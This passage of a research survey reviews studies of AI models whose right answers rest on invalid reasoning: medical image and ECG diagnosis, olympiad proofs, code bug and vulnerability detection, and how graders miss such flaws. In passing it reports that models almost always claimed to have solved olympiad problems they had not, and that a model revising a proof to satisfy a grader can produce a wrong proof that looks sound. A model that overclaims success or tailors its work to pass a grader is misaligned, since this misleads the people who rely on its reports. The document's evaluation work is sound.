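Some flaws were more damaging than others. In one case, GPT-4V identified malignant syphilis from several signs but did not attribute two skin lesions, shown from different angles, to the same cause. The remaining signs might still support the diagnosis. In another case, it picked the right answer but gave no sound reason to exclude Argyll Robertson pupil, a condition that looks similar but has a very different cause. A reader choosing between the two conditions would need that reason.

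The grading guide adds to the uncertainty because it reserves "incorrect" for reasoning that leads to an incorrect conclusion, so the label is awkward to apply when the choice is right. "Partially correct" also covers skipped steps and small logical faults, so the 35.5% probably mixes false statements with incomplete arguments. The figure is also for a model from 2023 and early 2024.

In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 94 questions from the 2025 examination. To measure directly how much the images mattered, they had the models answer with the right images, with no images, and with images from a different question. Two radiologists, who didn't know which model had written what, rated the models' descriptions of the right images from 1 to 5. The table counts a description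 as poor if its average rating was 2.5 or less.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the right images | 83 | 75 | 75 |
| Right answers with no images | 72 | 76 | 73 |
| Right answers with another question's images | 65 | 71 | 69 |
| Poor descriptions, all 94 answers | 13 | 27 | 34 |
| Share of right answers with a poor description | 2% to 16% | 11% to 36% | 20% to 45% |

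GPT-5.1 answered 69 of the 94 questions correctly when shown pictures from other questions. For that model and Claude Opus 4.5, a right answer was almost no evidence that the model had used the scan.

Miki and colleagues don't report how many right answers had poor descriptions, but their totals limit the possible share to the range in the last row. GPT-5.1 had 34 poor descriptions and only 19 wrong answers. Even if every wrong answer had a poor description, 15 of the 75 right answers must have had one too, or 20%. If no wrong answer had one, 34 right answers would have, or 45%. The same calculation gives 16% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a few months older. Gemini 3 Pro gave only eight more right answers than GPT-5.1 but wrote less than half as many poor descriptions.

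One question concerned a pregnant woman with a cyst on her left ovary. A nodule in the cyst wall looked like cancer, and the candidate had to work out that it wasn't. All four models correctly chose a benign endometriotic cyst. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 also put the cyst on the wrong side. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the nodule without assessing it. Only Gemini 3 Pro explained why it was probably harmless, citing its smooth edge, its appearance on the scan and the pregnancy. Verdict-only scoring gives all four full marks, although two skipped the question's main difficulty.

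Across the four models, 47 of the 109 poor descriptions included a lesion that wasn't there. Another 37 misdescribed a real lesion, 22 omitted one, and 3, all from GPT-5.1, ignored the image. Miki and colleagues think a better prompt might have raised some of GPT-5.1's low ratings, because the model had simply failed to describe what was in the picture. They also warn that a model can infer a plausible finding from the text of the question, be right by chance and still earn a high rating.

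Electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, leave less room for that kind of inference if the model gets only the trace. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) cropped 928 electrocardiograms to show only the waveforms and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely a heart attack was. An emergency physician and a cardiologist then separately graded a sample of the explanations and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

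| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 66.0% | 29.6% |
| Heart attacks recognised | 36.4% | 97.1% |
| Other cases correctly cleared | 76.2% | 6.2% |
| Explanations fully correct | 2 of 40 (5%) | 12 of 37 (32.4%) |
| Explanations partially correct | 15 of 40 | 5 of 37 |
| Explanations completely incorrect | 23 of 40 | 20 of 37 |

Both models did worse than a program that always answers "no heart attack", which would be right 74% of the time. The traces contained the necessary information, since specialised software reached 97%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had far worse verdicts than GPT-4o but more correct explanations. Its verdicts scored poorly because it reported a "definite" heart attack for nearly everyone.

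The 5% and 32.4% are shares of all the graded explanations, and Lee and colleagues don't report right and wrong verdicts separately. But they chose 20 right verdicts from each model for the sample. At most 2 of GPT-4o's 20 had a fully correct explanation, so at least 18 (90%) had a flawed one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least 8 of the 20 (40%) had a flawed explanation. The minimum for completely incorrect explanations is only 3 of 20 for each model, because the rest of those explanations could all belong to wrong verdicts.

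These minimums apply only to the sample. Half of its 20 right verdicts were on heart attack cases, compared with about 84% of all Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts. If the model's explanations fitted heart attacks better than other cases, the share of invalid explanations among all its right verdicts would be lower than in the sample.

### Grading with and without the case

When a model works only from written material, the evaluator can choose whether graders see the case. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) turned questions from the US medical licensing exam into open-ended questions and had GPT-4 list possible diagnoses before choosing one. It got 78% right. Two physicians then checked the first 100 rationales for false logic and medical errors. They didn't see the question or the right answer,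 and they didn't know whether GPT-4's answer had been marked correct.

The physicians found false logic behind 18% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. If 78% of these 100 answers were right, as in the full test, an answer with a detected fault had about a 50% chance of being right, compared with 89% for an answer without one. The physicians' reading therefore helped predict whether a diagnosis was right, but a fault was far from proof that it was wrong.

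The 18% figure may be wrong. If 18% of the rationales for right answers had at least one inaccuracy, the average would be at least 0.18 inaccuracies per right answer, but Savage and colleagues report 0.11. The corresponding figures for wrong answers, 65% and 0.82, are consistent with each other.

Savage and colleagues withheld the question to imitate a physician who reads a model's account of a patient without examining the patient. Such a reader can catch a bad inference or a false statement about a disease, but not a false statement about the patient. One worked example in their prompt describes an 80-year-old woman who becomes breathless after a hip operation, with a temperature of 38.6 °C and pinpoint red spots on her chest. The diagnosis is a fat embolism, a blockage caused by fat in the blood. A rationale that gave her a normal temperature, or left out a symptom pointing to another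 disease, would look sound to someone who had never seen the case. The physicians' count therefore probably misses some invalid rationales.

Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, gave their grader much more information. They put 203 questions from a US exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons to GPT-5 and requested an answer, brief reasoning and one supporting reference for each. GPT-5 got 78.3% right. A single reviewer compared the reasoning behind 44 randomly chosen right answers with the official explanations.

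In 42 of the 44 right answers, the reasoning fully agreed with the official explanation. In one it agreed in part, and in one it was irrelevant or missing. Faulty reasoning therefore accompanied 4.5% of right answers, although with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 15%. The researchers describe the reviewer as blind to whether the answers were correct, but that is hard to reconcile with a design in which only right answers received a reasoning score and the official explanation was available for comparison.

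The references were much worse. Seven of the same 44 right answers cited a source that the reviewer couldn't find or that didn't support GPT-5's claim, as did 22 of the 44 wrong answers. If such a citation counts as a false statement in the rationale, between 16% and 20% of the right answers had an invalid rationale, depending on how much the bad references and bad reasoning overlapped. A trainee could accept most of those rationales as explanations of why the answer is right, unless they meant to look up the guideline.

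The questions, the length of the rationales and the information given to graders all changed along with the model, so the fall from Savage and colleagues' 18% to this 4.5% doesn't establish progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### Reasoning that doesn't support the answer

Graders can also judge which answer the reasoning supports without seeing the model's verdict. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, used this method for multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and politics, in six languages. They collected more than 65,000 chains of thought from six Llama and Qwen models, translated them into English and removed the final answer. The grader then chose the option that the reasoning supported or marked the reasoning as inconclusive. If that choice differed from the model's answer, the reasoning counted as unsupportive.

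The table averages the results over the six models.

| Language | Right answers | Unsupportive reasoning, right answers | Unsupportive reasoning, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8% | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Spanish | 84.7% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | 82.1% | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| Arabic | 79.7% | 1.5% | 18.2% |
| Korean | 79.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Hindi | 78.2% | 1.9% | 21.4% |

Ovalle and colleagues emphasise that reasoning fails to support the answer at least twice as often in languages with non-Latin scripts, which is true when right and wrong answers are counted together. Among right answers, the difference comes almost entirely from Korean, and Ukrainian does slightly better than English. In Hindi and Arabic, the overall rate is high mainly because the models gave more wrong answers, and their reasoning supported wrong answers less often than right ones.

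The Korean result could come from the models or from the translation. The researchers had a native speaker check 30 translations from Spanish, 2 of which contained errors, but they report no such check for Korean.

The method is good at finding answers that the model's reasoning doesn't support, as in one Korean-language example. The question was what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. The model's output described the share as considerable, suggested 40% or 55%, and stated that more data was needed. This reasoning gave no grounds for whichever figure the model then chose.

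People made only 72 of the study's annotations, and Llama-4-Scout, one of the tested models, judged the rest. It picked the same option as the human graders on 15 of the 24 items that allowed a comparison. With a grader this unreliable, rates of 1% or 2% could be mostly grading errors. One printed example appears to contain such an error. The reasoning rejects option A, on the grounds that Africa doesn't have the lowest economic growth, and chooses D, but Llama-4-Scout recorded that the reasoning supported A.

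The test is also much easier to pass than the physicians' grading of GPT-4V. A chain of thought full of invented history counts as supportive if it leads to the option the model chose. The low rates in the table show that these models seldom contradicted themselves when they reached a right answer, but not how often their facts were wrong. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) separates faulty reasoning from wrong facts with a category for reasoning errors despite factual accuracy, but its hand-read sample was too small for statistical tests.

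### Right answers that nobody read

Many medical evaluations have people read rationales but don't report how many right verdicts had a bad rationale. For *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination* (Tanaka, Nakata and colleagues, 2024), two physicians assessed GPT-4's explanations for 262 questions from the Japanese exam. The paper analyses only the 56 failures and gives no results for the explanations behind the 206 right answers.

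Other studies report average ratings. In *ClinicRealm* (2026), five clinicians rated models' reasoning about whether patients would die in hospital or return within 30 days, with averages from 2.80 to 4.65 out of 5. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026), three radiologists gave a model's explanations of errors in radiology reports an average of 4.57. These averages don't show what share of the rationales were invalid. If 80% of explanations got a 5 and 20% got a 3, the average would be 4.6, and the evaluator would still have to decide whether a 3 counts as invalid.

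Some recent work uses models instead of people to assess rationales. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) examines 238 right answers that GPT-5.2 gave on Spanish exams for health professionals. Other models classified the rationales as clinical reasoning or mere recall, and no clinician has validated their labels.

Reviewing only the wrong answers made more sense when models gave more of them. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) reports scores of 95.6% to 97.2% for four models on 793 questions from the Japanese medical exam. A physician and a medical student reviewed the wrong answers. For the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had about 22 to review, which left about 771 right answers unreviewed. If 4.5% of those had faulty reasoning, the rate Singh and Chandrasekhar found for GPT-5 on orthopaedic questions, that would be about 35 answers,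 more than the model got wrong.

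## Regrading right answers in mathematics and code

Evaluators in mathematics rely on final answers even more than those in medicine do, because software can compare a number with an answer key almost without error. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro checked 800 answers to olympiad problems, and its verdicts differed from those of human graders on only 9. Developers also train models on final answers, since a program can reward each right one automatically.

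A right answer can still come from an unsound step. Suppose a model adds the first 50 odd numbers by checking that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², then extending the pattern to get 50² = 2,500. The answer is right, but three cases don't prove a pattern. For example, if you place points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one to five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32. For the odd numbers, one more line would have proved the pattern: n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1, so each odd number is the difference between one square and the next.

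Test designers can make such guesses harder. In one problem, Luong and colleagues replaced the variable n with a specific number to make the pattern harder to spot. They still consider a short answer to an olympiad problem much easier to guess than to derive, and many olympiad problems have no short answer.

### The 2025 US olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which all require proofs. Each model tried each problem four times. Four graders, all with experience of national team selection or the international olympiad, marked the solutions from 0 to 7, with two graders per problem.

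The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini got between 8 and 10.3 points, and the other seven models got 2 or fewer. The leading models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems.

Problem 5 shows how far apart an answer and a proof can be. It asks for every positive whole number k that makes this expression a whole number for all positive n:

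(C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. Trying a few even values of k then suggests the right answer, "all even numbers". The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

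The model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave only "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer. An answer key would mark the attempt wrong, although its reasoning was more complete than its answer.

The graders also recorded the first mistake in each failed solution. Flawed logic was the most common kind, while the models were generally good at algebra and arithmetic. Answer-only tests tend to miss logical errors, because a missing argument, unlike an arithmetic slip, usually leaves the final number correct. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

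*Proof or Bluff?* can't show how often a right answer comes with an invalid proof, because most of the problems have no separate answer to mark. The blinding was also incomplete, because Petrov and colleagues added five models after the first round of grading and the graders could tell that these solutions were new. All four of the leading models were in that group, though the incomplete blinding alone seems very unlikely to explain a gap of six points or more.

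### Right answers with unsound solutions

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, directly measured the gap between right answers and valid reasoning. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, includes 146 problems with a definite final answer, solved by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning with the official solutions at hand, and three experts reviewed each judgment. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it.

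| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 (54%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training collection | 56 | 52 | 30 (58%) |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 (50%) |

Scoring only the verdict gives 80.1%, while joint scoring, which also requires a valid rationale, gives 39.7%. Half of the right answers had an invalid rationale, including all of those on the IMO problems. The graders used the category "solution by guess" for conclusions based on examples or an unproved pattern.

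Guo and colleagues warn that flawed solutions may spread through training data, and state that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from OpenMathReasoning contain flaws. In their results table, however, 57.7% is the share of right answers from that source with *sound* reasoning. They seem to have reversed the figure. If so, the share with flaws is 42.3%, which is still high for training data.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compares models on the same problems. Thirteen former olympiad contestants and national finalists marked its 5,062 proofs, written by six models, as correct or incorrect. For one part, the researchers took 112 problems from MathArena, which normally checks only final answers. They kept the solutions with the right answer and had the graders read the proofs.

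Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores for final answers, but when the proof also had to be correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% and o3 almost 30%. They also report that 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. This means that between about 30% and 40% of o3's right answers had an invalid proof, depending on whether the 59.5% covers all its answers or only the right ones.

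The researchers had each model retry a problem until it got a right answer. Repeated attempts give a guesser more chances, so these rates may be higher than they would be for first attempts. The researchers also estimate that each grader misjudges about 5% of proofs. If graders are equally likely to misjudge valid and invalid proofs, a measured rate of 8% corresponds to a true rate of about 3%. The same correction hardly changes the result for o3.

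### Why a later benchmark found far fewer

In 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported a much lower rate for their set of 150 puzzle-like problems. Fourteen models produced 2,100 solutions, and 996 had the right answer. Of these, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less out of 10 for their reasoning. The researchers call them "lucky guesses".

Gemini 3 Pro compared each step of a solution with the list of necessary steps and marked the step valid or invalid. The score starts at ten times the share of valid steps. The solution then loses up to 3 points if its length differs from the reference and up to 5 for its first error, with the largest deduction for an error at the start. The human annotators used a different rubric, with 7 points for reasoning and 3 for the answer.

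A five-step solution of the expected length with one invalid step starts with 8 points. If the first step is invalid, the solution loses 5 points and counts as a lucky guess, with a score of 3. If the last step is invalid, the solution loses fewer points, stays above 3 and doesn't count. Joint scoring would reject both. A solution with no invalid steps can't score below 7, so each of the 66 lucky guesses must contain at least one step that Gemini 3 Pro rejected. Many more solutions with a rejected step may score above the cut-off, so 6.6% is a minimum for the share with an invalid step, as judged by this grader.

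| Study | Right answers with a failing rationale | What counts as failing | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 50% | Any step that doesn't follow | People |
| Dekoninck and colleagues, o3 | About 30% to 40% | An incorrect proof, with small omissions allowed | People |
| Dekoninck and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 8% | The same | People |
| Zheng and colleagues | 6.6% | A score of 3 or less out of 10 | Gemini 3 Pro |

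How often right answers rest on invalid reasoning depends on the choice of problems. With the same two models, rule and pool of graders, Guo and colleagues found invalid reasoning behind 42% of right answers to problems from one source and 100% from another. The rate also depends on the model. In the Open Proof Corpus, it was several times higher for o3 than for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same problems. Either difference alone could produce most of the spread in the table. The puzzles that Zheng and colleagues used also need only about five steps on average, so an argument has fewer places to fail than in a typical IMO proof.

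The rule must account for some of the difference, because the 3-point cut-off accepts solutions that Guo and colleagues would reject. To find out how much, someone would have to grade the same right answers under both rules, and then have people and Gemini 3 Pro grade them under a single rule.

### Right about the program, wrong about the fault

Programmers run code on test cases and check the output. Like checking only the final answer in mathematics, this doesn't examine the reasoning.

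In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning from three kinds of coding task, along with experts' judgments of whether the reasoning was correct.

| Task | Model | Rationales | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | DeepSeek-R1 | 230 | 160 (70%) |
| Fixing reported problems in real software | DeepSeek-R1 | 111 | 90 (81%) |
| Summarising code | GPT-4o | 139 | 27 (19%) |
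| Deciding whether a program has a bug | GPT-4o | 252 | 99 (39%) |

In one of the function-writing tasks, the model had to reset Python's logging system, which records what a program does. The second of its ten planned steps was to call `logging.shutdown()`. According to Python's documentation, that function should be called only when a program exits, and nothing should use the logging system afterward, so the experts marked the reasoning incorrect. A grader who didn't know this or look it up would probably have accepted the plan, because it reads well.

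These percentages cover right and wrong outputs together. Bug detection is the closest to this report's subject because its verdict is yes or no, but Li and colleagues don't state how many of the 252 verdicts were right. The number can be roughly estimated from their test of how well automatic graders' scores predict a right verdict. On the measure they used, random scores get about the share of right verdicts. Graders that did no better than chance got around 0.84, so roughly 212 verdicts were right and 40 wrong. The experts' rules require a rationale to acknowledge every bug that affects the program's behaviour and to invent none, so a wrong verdict can hardly have a correct rationale. If all 40 wrong verdicts had incorrect rationales, the other 59 incorrect rationales would belong to right verdicts, or about 28% of the right verdicts.

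*Beyond True or False* (2026) reports a similar figure for security flaws. It found that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts on whether code is vulnerable rest on wrong logic. In one case, a C function writes text to memory with `sprintf` and `strncpy`, and the fault is in the use of `strncpy`. The model correctly calls the function vulnerable, but it blames `sprintf` and praises the faulty `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who trusted this report would rewrite the wrong line and leave the vulnerability in place.

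Whether a model has named the wrong cause depends on how strictly the grader compares its explanation with the documented cause. *DREA* (2026) includes a measure, the Lucky Hit Rate, for cases where a model correctly flags vulnerable code but gives incorrect reasoning. The reasoning has to match the official record of the vulnerability's type, location and root cause, so it counts as wrong if the model names a plausible but different flaw. This makes grading consistent, but programs can have more than one flaw, and a model that finds an unrecorded one has not made a mistake. As with the false health claims, a grader should check an unexpected explanation before rejecting it.

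*SBVUL* (2026), from November, has results for much newer models. It tests them on 200 pairs of functions. One function in each pair has a vulnerability, and the other is the same function after programmers fixed it. A model has to classify both correctly to get the pair right, so a model that calls everything vulnerable classifies half of the functions correctly but gets no pairs right. This test resembles the earlier suggestion to correct the month in the bridge summary and ask again.

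Anthropic's Opus 5.5 classified 84 pairs correctly at its highest effort setting and 78 at medium effort, compared with 59 for DeepSeek V4.1, 52 for Sonnet 5.5 and 47 for Qwen 3.8. In most of the errors, the model gave both functions the same label, usually safe for Qwen and vulnerable for the others. When the model also had to identify the actual vulnerability, Opus 5.5's score fell to 73 pairs, but its lead over DeepSeek V4.1 grew.

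Opus 5.5 therefore lost at most 11 of its 84 pairs, or 13%, well below 30.3%. Better models may be part of the reason. The pairs probably also help, because a model that guesses "vulnerable" correctly on the first function tends to repeat that answer on the second, where it is wrong. If so, an evaluator who can build such pairs removes many of the lucky verdicts before anyone reads a rationale.

Software can also do some of the reading. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's reasoning about memory errors in C and C++ into a structured record and checks much of it mechanically. When a function had many loops, the reasoning often failed to cover every path through the code. Models that graded the reasoning only by reading it missed 87% of the flaws the tool detected.

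### Rejecting a solution for the wrong reason

Graders also give verdicts and reasons, and they can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, tested this with long solutions in which experts had already identified the errors. Graders first decided whether a solution was correct or flawed, then said what was wrong with the flawed ones. The graders were models from 2024 and 2025 and, for some subjects, human experts.

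In a test using arguments about whether a program works, the best model scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect, at separating accurate arguments from flawed ones, but it named the listed error in only 76.8% of the flawed ones. In another test, on medical questions, the best model scored 0.94 and named the error in 80.4% of cases, while a single clinician scored 0.55 and named it in 34.4%.

The longer version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that human programmers rejected 91.6% of 633 arguments that reached the wrong conclusion about a program, but named the listed error in 59.6% of the 633. At least 35% of their right rejections therefore didn't name the listed error, a rate not far from those for models in the code studies above.

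Some of those rejections may have had good reasons. An argument can contain several errors, but the researchers used a model to check whether each explanation matched a single annotator's description. A programmer who found a different real error would have got no credit.

The hardest arguments reached the right conclusion about the program through faulty reasoning. The best model named the listed error in 40.1% of these arguments, and the human experts named it in 26.4%. Recchia and colleagues noticed that both people and models often missed subtle errors when the conclusion was right.

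GPT-4 wrote one argument with the right conclusion for each of 648 programs, and annotators found problems in 323 of the arguments, almost exactly half. This isn't a natural error rate, because the researchers chose faulty programs that GPT-4 had failed to recognise as faulty, then prompted it to explain the bug.

### Proof-writing in late 2026

Most of the models in these mathematics studies are now old, and newer models are far better at writing proofs. IMO-Bench, a set of tests that Luong and colleagues published in November 2025, is a useful starting point. It includes 400 problems with short answers and 60 that require proofs, half of them basic and half advanced. Human experts graded the proofs.

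| System | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (olympiad version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |

Grok 4 scored higher than GPT-5 on short answers but lower on both sets of proofs. In these results, a good score for answers was a poor guide to how well a model could write proofs. Because the columns cover different problems, the gap between GPT-5's 65.6% and 20.0% doesn't measure how many of its right answers had bad proofs.

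A few months later, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 87.6% on the advanced proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of about $9 per problem. A model grader gave that score, but human experts had closely agreed with the grader on runs with two earlier Gemini models.

The researchers achieved this by organising many calls to an ordinary model. The model writes four solutions, and separate copies grade them. If none passes three gradings, the model picks out the unproved claims on which the best attempts depend. It then tries to prove each claim and its opposite in a fresh session, without the surrounding argument, and uses whatever it has proved in the next attempt. The researchers added this step because a model that keeps revising a proof to satisfy a grader can produce a wrong proof that looks fine. Human graders could also examine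 doubtful claims separately, since a claim is easier to judge without the persuasive text around it.

Claude 4.6 Opus scored 23.8% on the advanced proofs in a single call and 85.7% with the full procedure. A joint score for "Claude 4.6 Opus" would mean little unless the evaluator said which of the two they had tested.

Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote (Xiaohongshu) got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 a year earlier, according to the same article. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) adds that a Huawei system also got full marks. The olympiad awards points for proofs, so neither system reached a right answer through seriously flawed reasoning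 on the six problems.

The rates of 50% and 30% from 2025 therefore don't apply to the strongest current systems on contest problems. They may still be relevant to cheaper models, single calls and harder mathematics, but confirming that would require new measurements.

### What a proof checker leaves for people

A model can also write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. If the model merely assumes that a pattern continues, the checker rejects the proof. A right answer with an invalid formal proof can't pass, so nobody has to read the steps to see whether they follow.

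In 2025, requiring this certainty meant that models solved far fewer problems. Dekoninck and colleagues compared ordinary and formal proofs on problems from the Putnam competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the problems in their sample, while the best specialised model for formal proofs solved less than 19% of the full set. A more elaborate private system, Seed-Prover, had reached 50%. Petrov and colleagues add that formal checking can be too harsh for grading, because it rejects an otherwise sound proof over a minor error.

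People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In the Putnam question discussed earlier, about 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ, the right answer is n = 1. But the natural numbers in Lean include zero, so if the translator forgets to require that a, b and c are positive, a = b = c = 0 is a solution for every positive n. The checker will then accept a valid proof that every positive n works, which is the wrong answer to the original problem.

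When a model explains a formal proof in prose, the explanation needs a grader too. Even if a computer has checked the proof, the prose can skip a case or describe a different argument. The theorem is still true, but most readers will learn the reasons for it from the unchecked explanation.

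## Whether graders notice an invalid rationale behind a right verdict

The reported rate of invalid rationales will be too low if graders overlook faults behind right verdicts, and too high if they object to sound rationales. Psychologists had reasons to expect the first mistake decades before anyone graded a language model.

### Believable conclusions and good outcomes

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed from each. One passage contained this argument: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

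The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, which would also hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. The premises do prove that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. The researchers swapped terms in this way so they could pair both valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The table shows how many students accepted each kind of argument.

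| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, the argument's validity made no difference. In two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, the effect was smaller but still large. Students accepted 66% and 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 13% and 6% of those with unbelievable ones. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found the bias again in 157 people, who were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

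Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure.

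Each student rated both versions of a case, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one version. The effect was larger, and it appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

Being swayed by the result is sometimes justified. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, but is irrelevant once the judge has all that information. A right verdict is likewise some evidence of a sound rationale, so a grader who can't follow a step may reasonably give it the benefit of the doubt. But joint scoring is meant to check the rationale separately, and a grader who lets the verdict settle doubtful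 steps in effect counts the verdict twice.

### Flawed solutions with the right answer

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested graders on solutions with deliberately flawed reasoning. Their dataset, VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), has 1,001 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. The researchers took correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning in one of four ways without changing the answer.

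| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | They removed a fact from the question, so the solution relies on something nobody stated | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | They put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing step | They deleted a step that the argument needs | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | They had a model assert the answer in academic language instead of deriving it | 256 |

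They also made two control sets. One pairs the original problems with their correct solutions, and the other with solutions whose reasoning and answer are both wrong. Graders scored each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct. A grade counted as accurate if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less than 3.

The human graders were 195 people in the United States, recruited online. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three from each set. They earned a ten-cent bonus for every accurate answer. Nine models did the same tasks.

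| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Sound solutions accepted | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Flawed solutions caught, wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Flawed solutions caught, right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% (o1) to 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) |

GPT-5 caught 51.6% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 79%. Most of the models could solve nearly all the problems but were worse at catching these flawed solutions than people recruited online with at least a high-school education.

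The comparison favors the human graders because they graded only grade-school word problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they missed more faults. The human graders also rejected 17% of the sound solutions, and a grader who objects more often will catch more faults. Even with the harder problems included, Claude Fable 5 caught more faults than the human graders and rejected fewer sound solutions.

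### Evidence that the right answer causes the misses

The models caught almost every flawed solution that ended in a wrong answer, but that doesn't prove that right answers misled them. The two sets contain different kinds of flaw, and an arithmetic mistake may be easier to spot than a deleted step. Sun and colleagues therefore took solutions that a model had wrongly accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. In four models whose internal activity they could inspect, this changed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts from valid to invalid, depending on the model.

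They then left the right answer in the text and replaced only the model's internal activity at that position with the activity they had recorded for the wrong answer. This changed between 52.2% and 85.6% of the verdicts, so in at least half of these cases the model had accepted the flawed reasoning only because it had registered a right answer.

A solution that ends in the wrong number deserves rejection whatever its steps, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the model had found the original flaw. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often had, since it identified and penalised a flaw much more often after the substitution. But another model classified that reasoning, and it agreed with human labels in only 75 of 100 cases.

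The written reasoning also shows how graders make mistakes. Some models solved the problem first, found that the answers matched, and then passed the steps with little scrutiny. Others noticed something odd and made up a justification for it.

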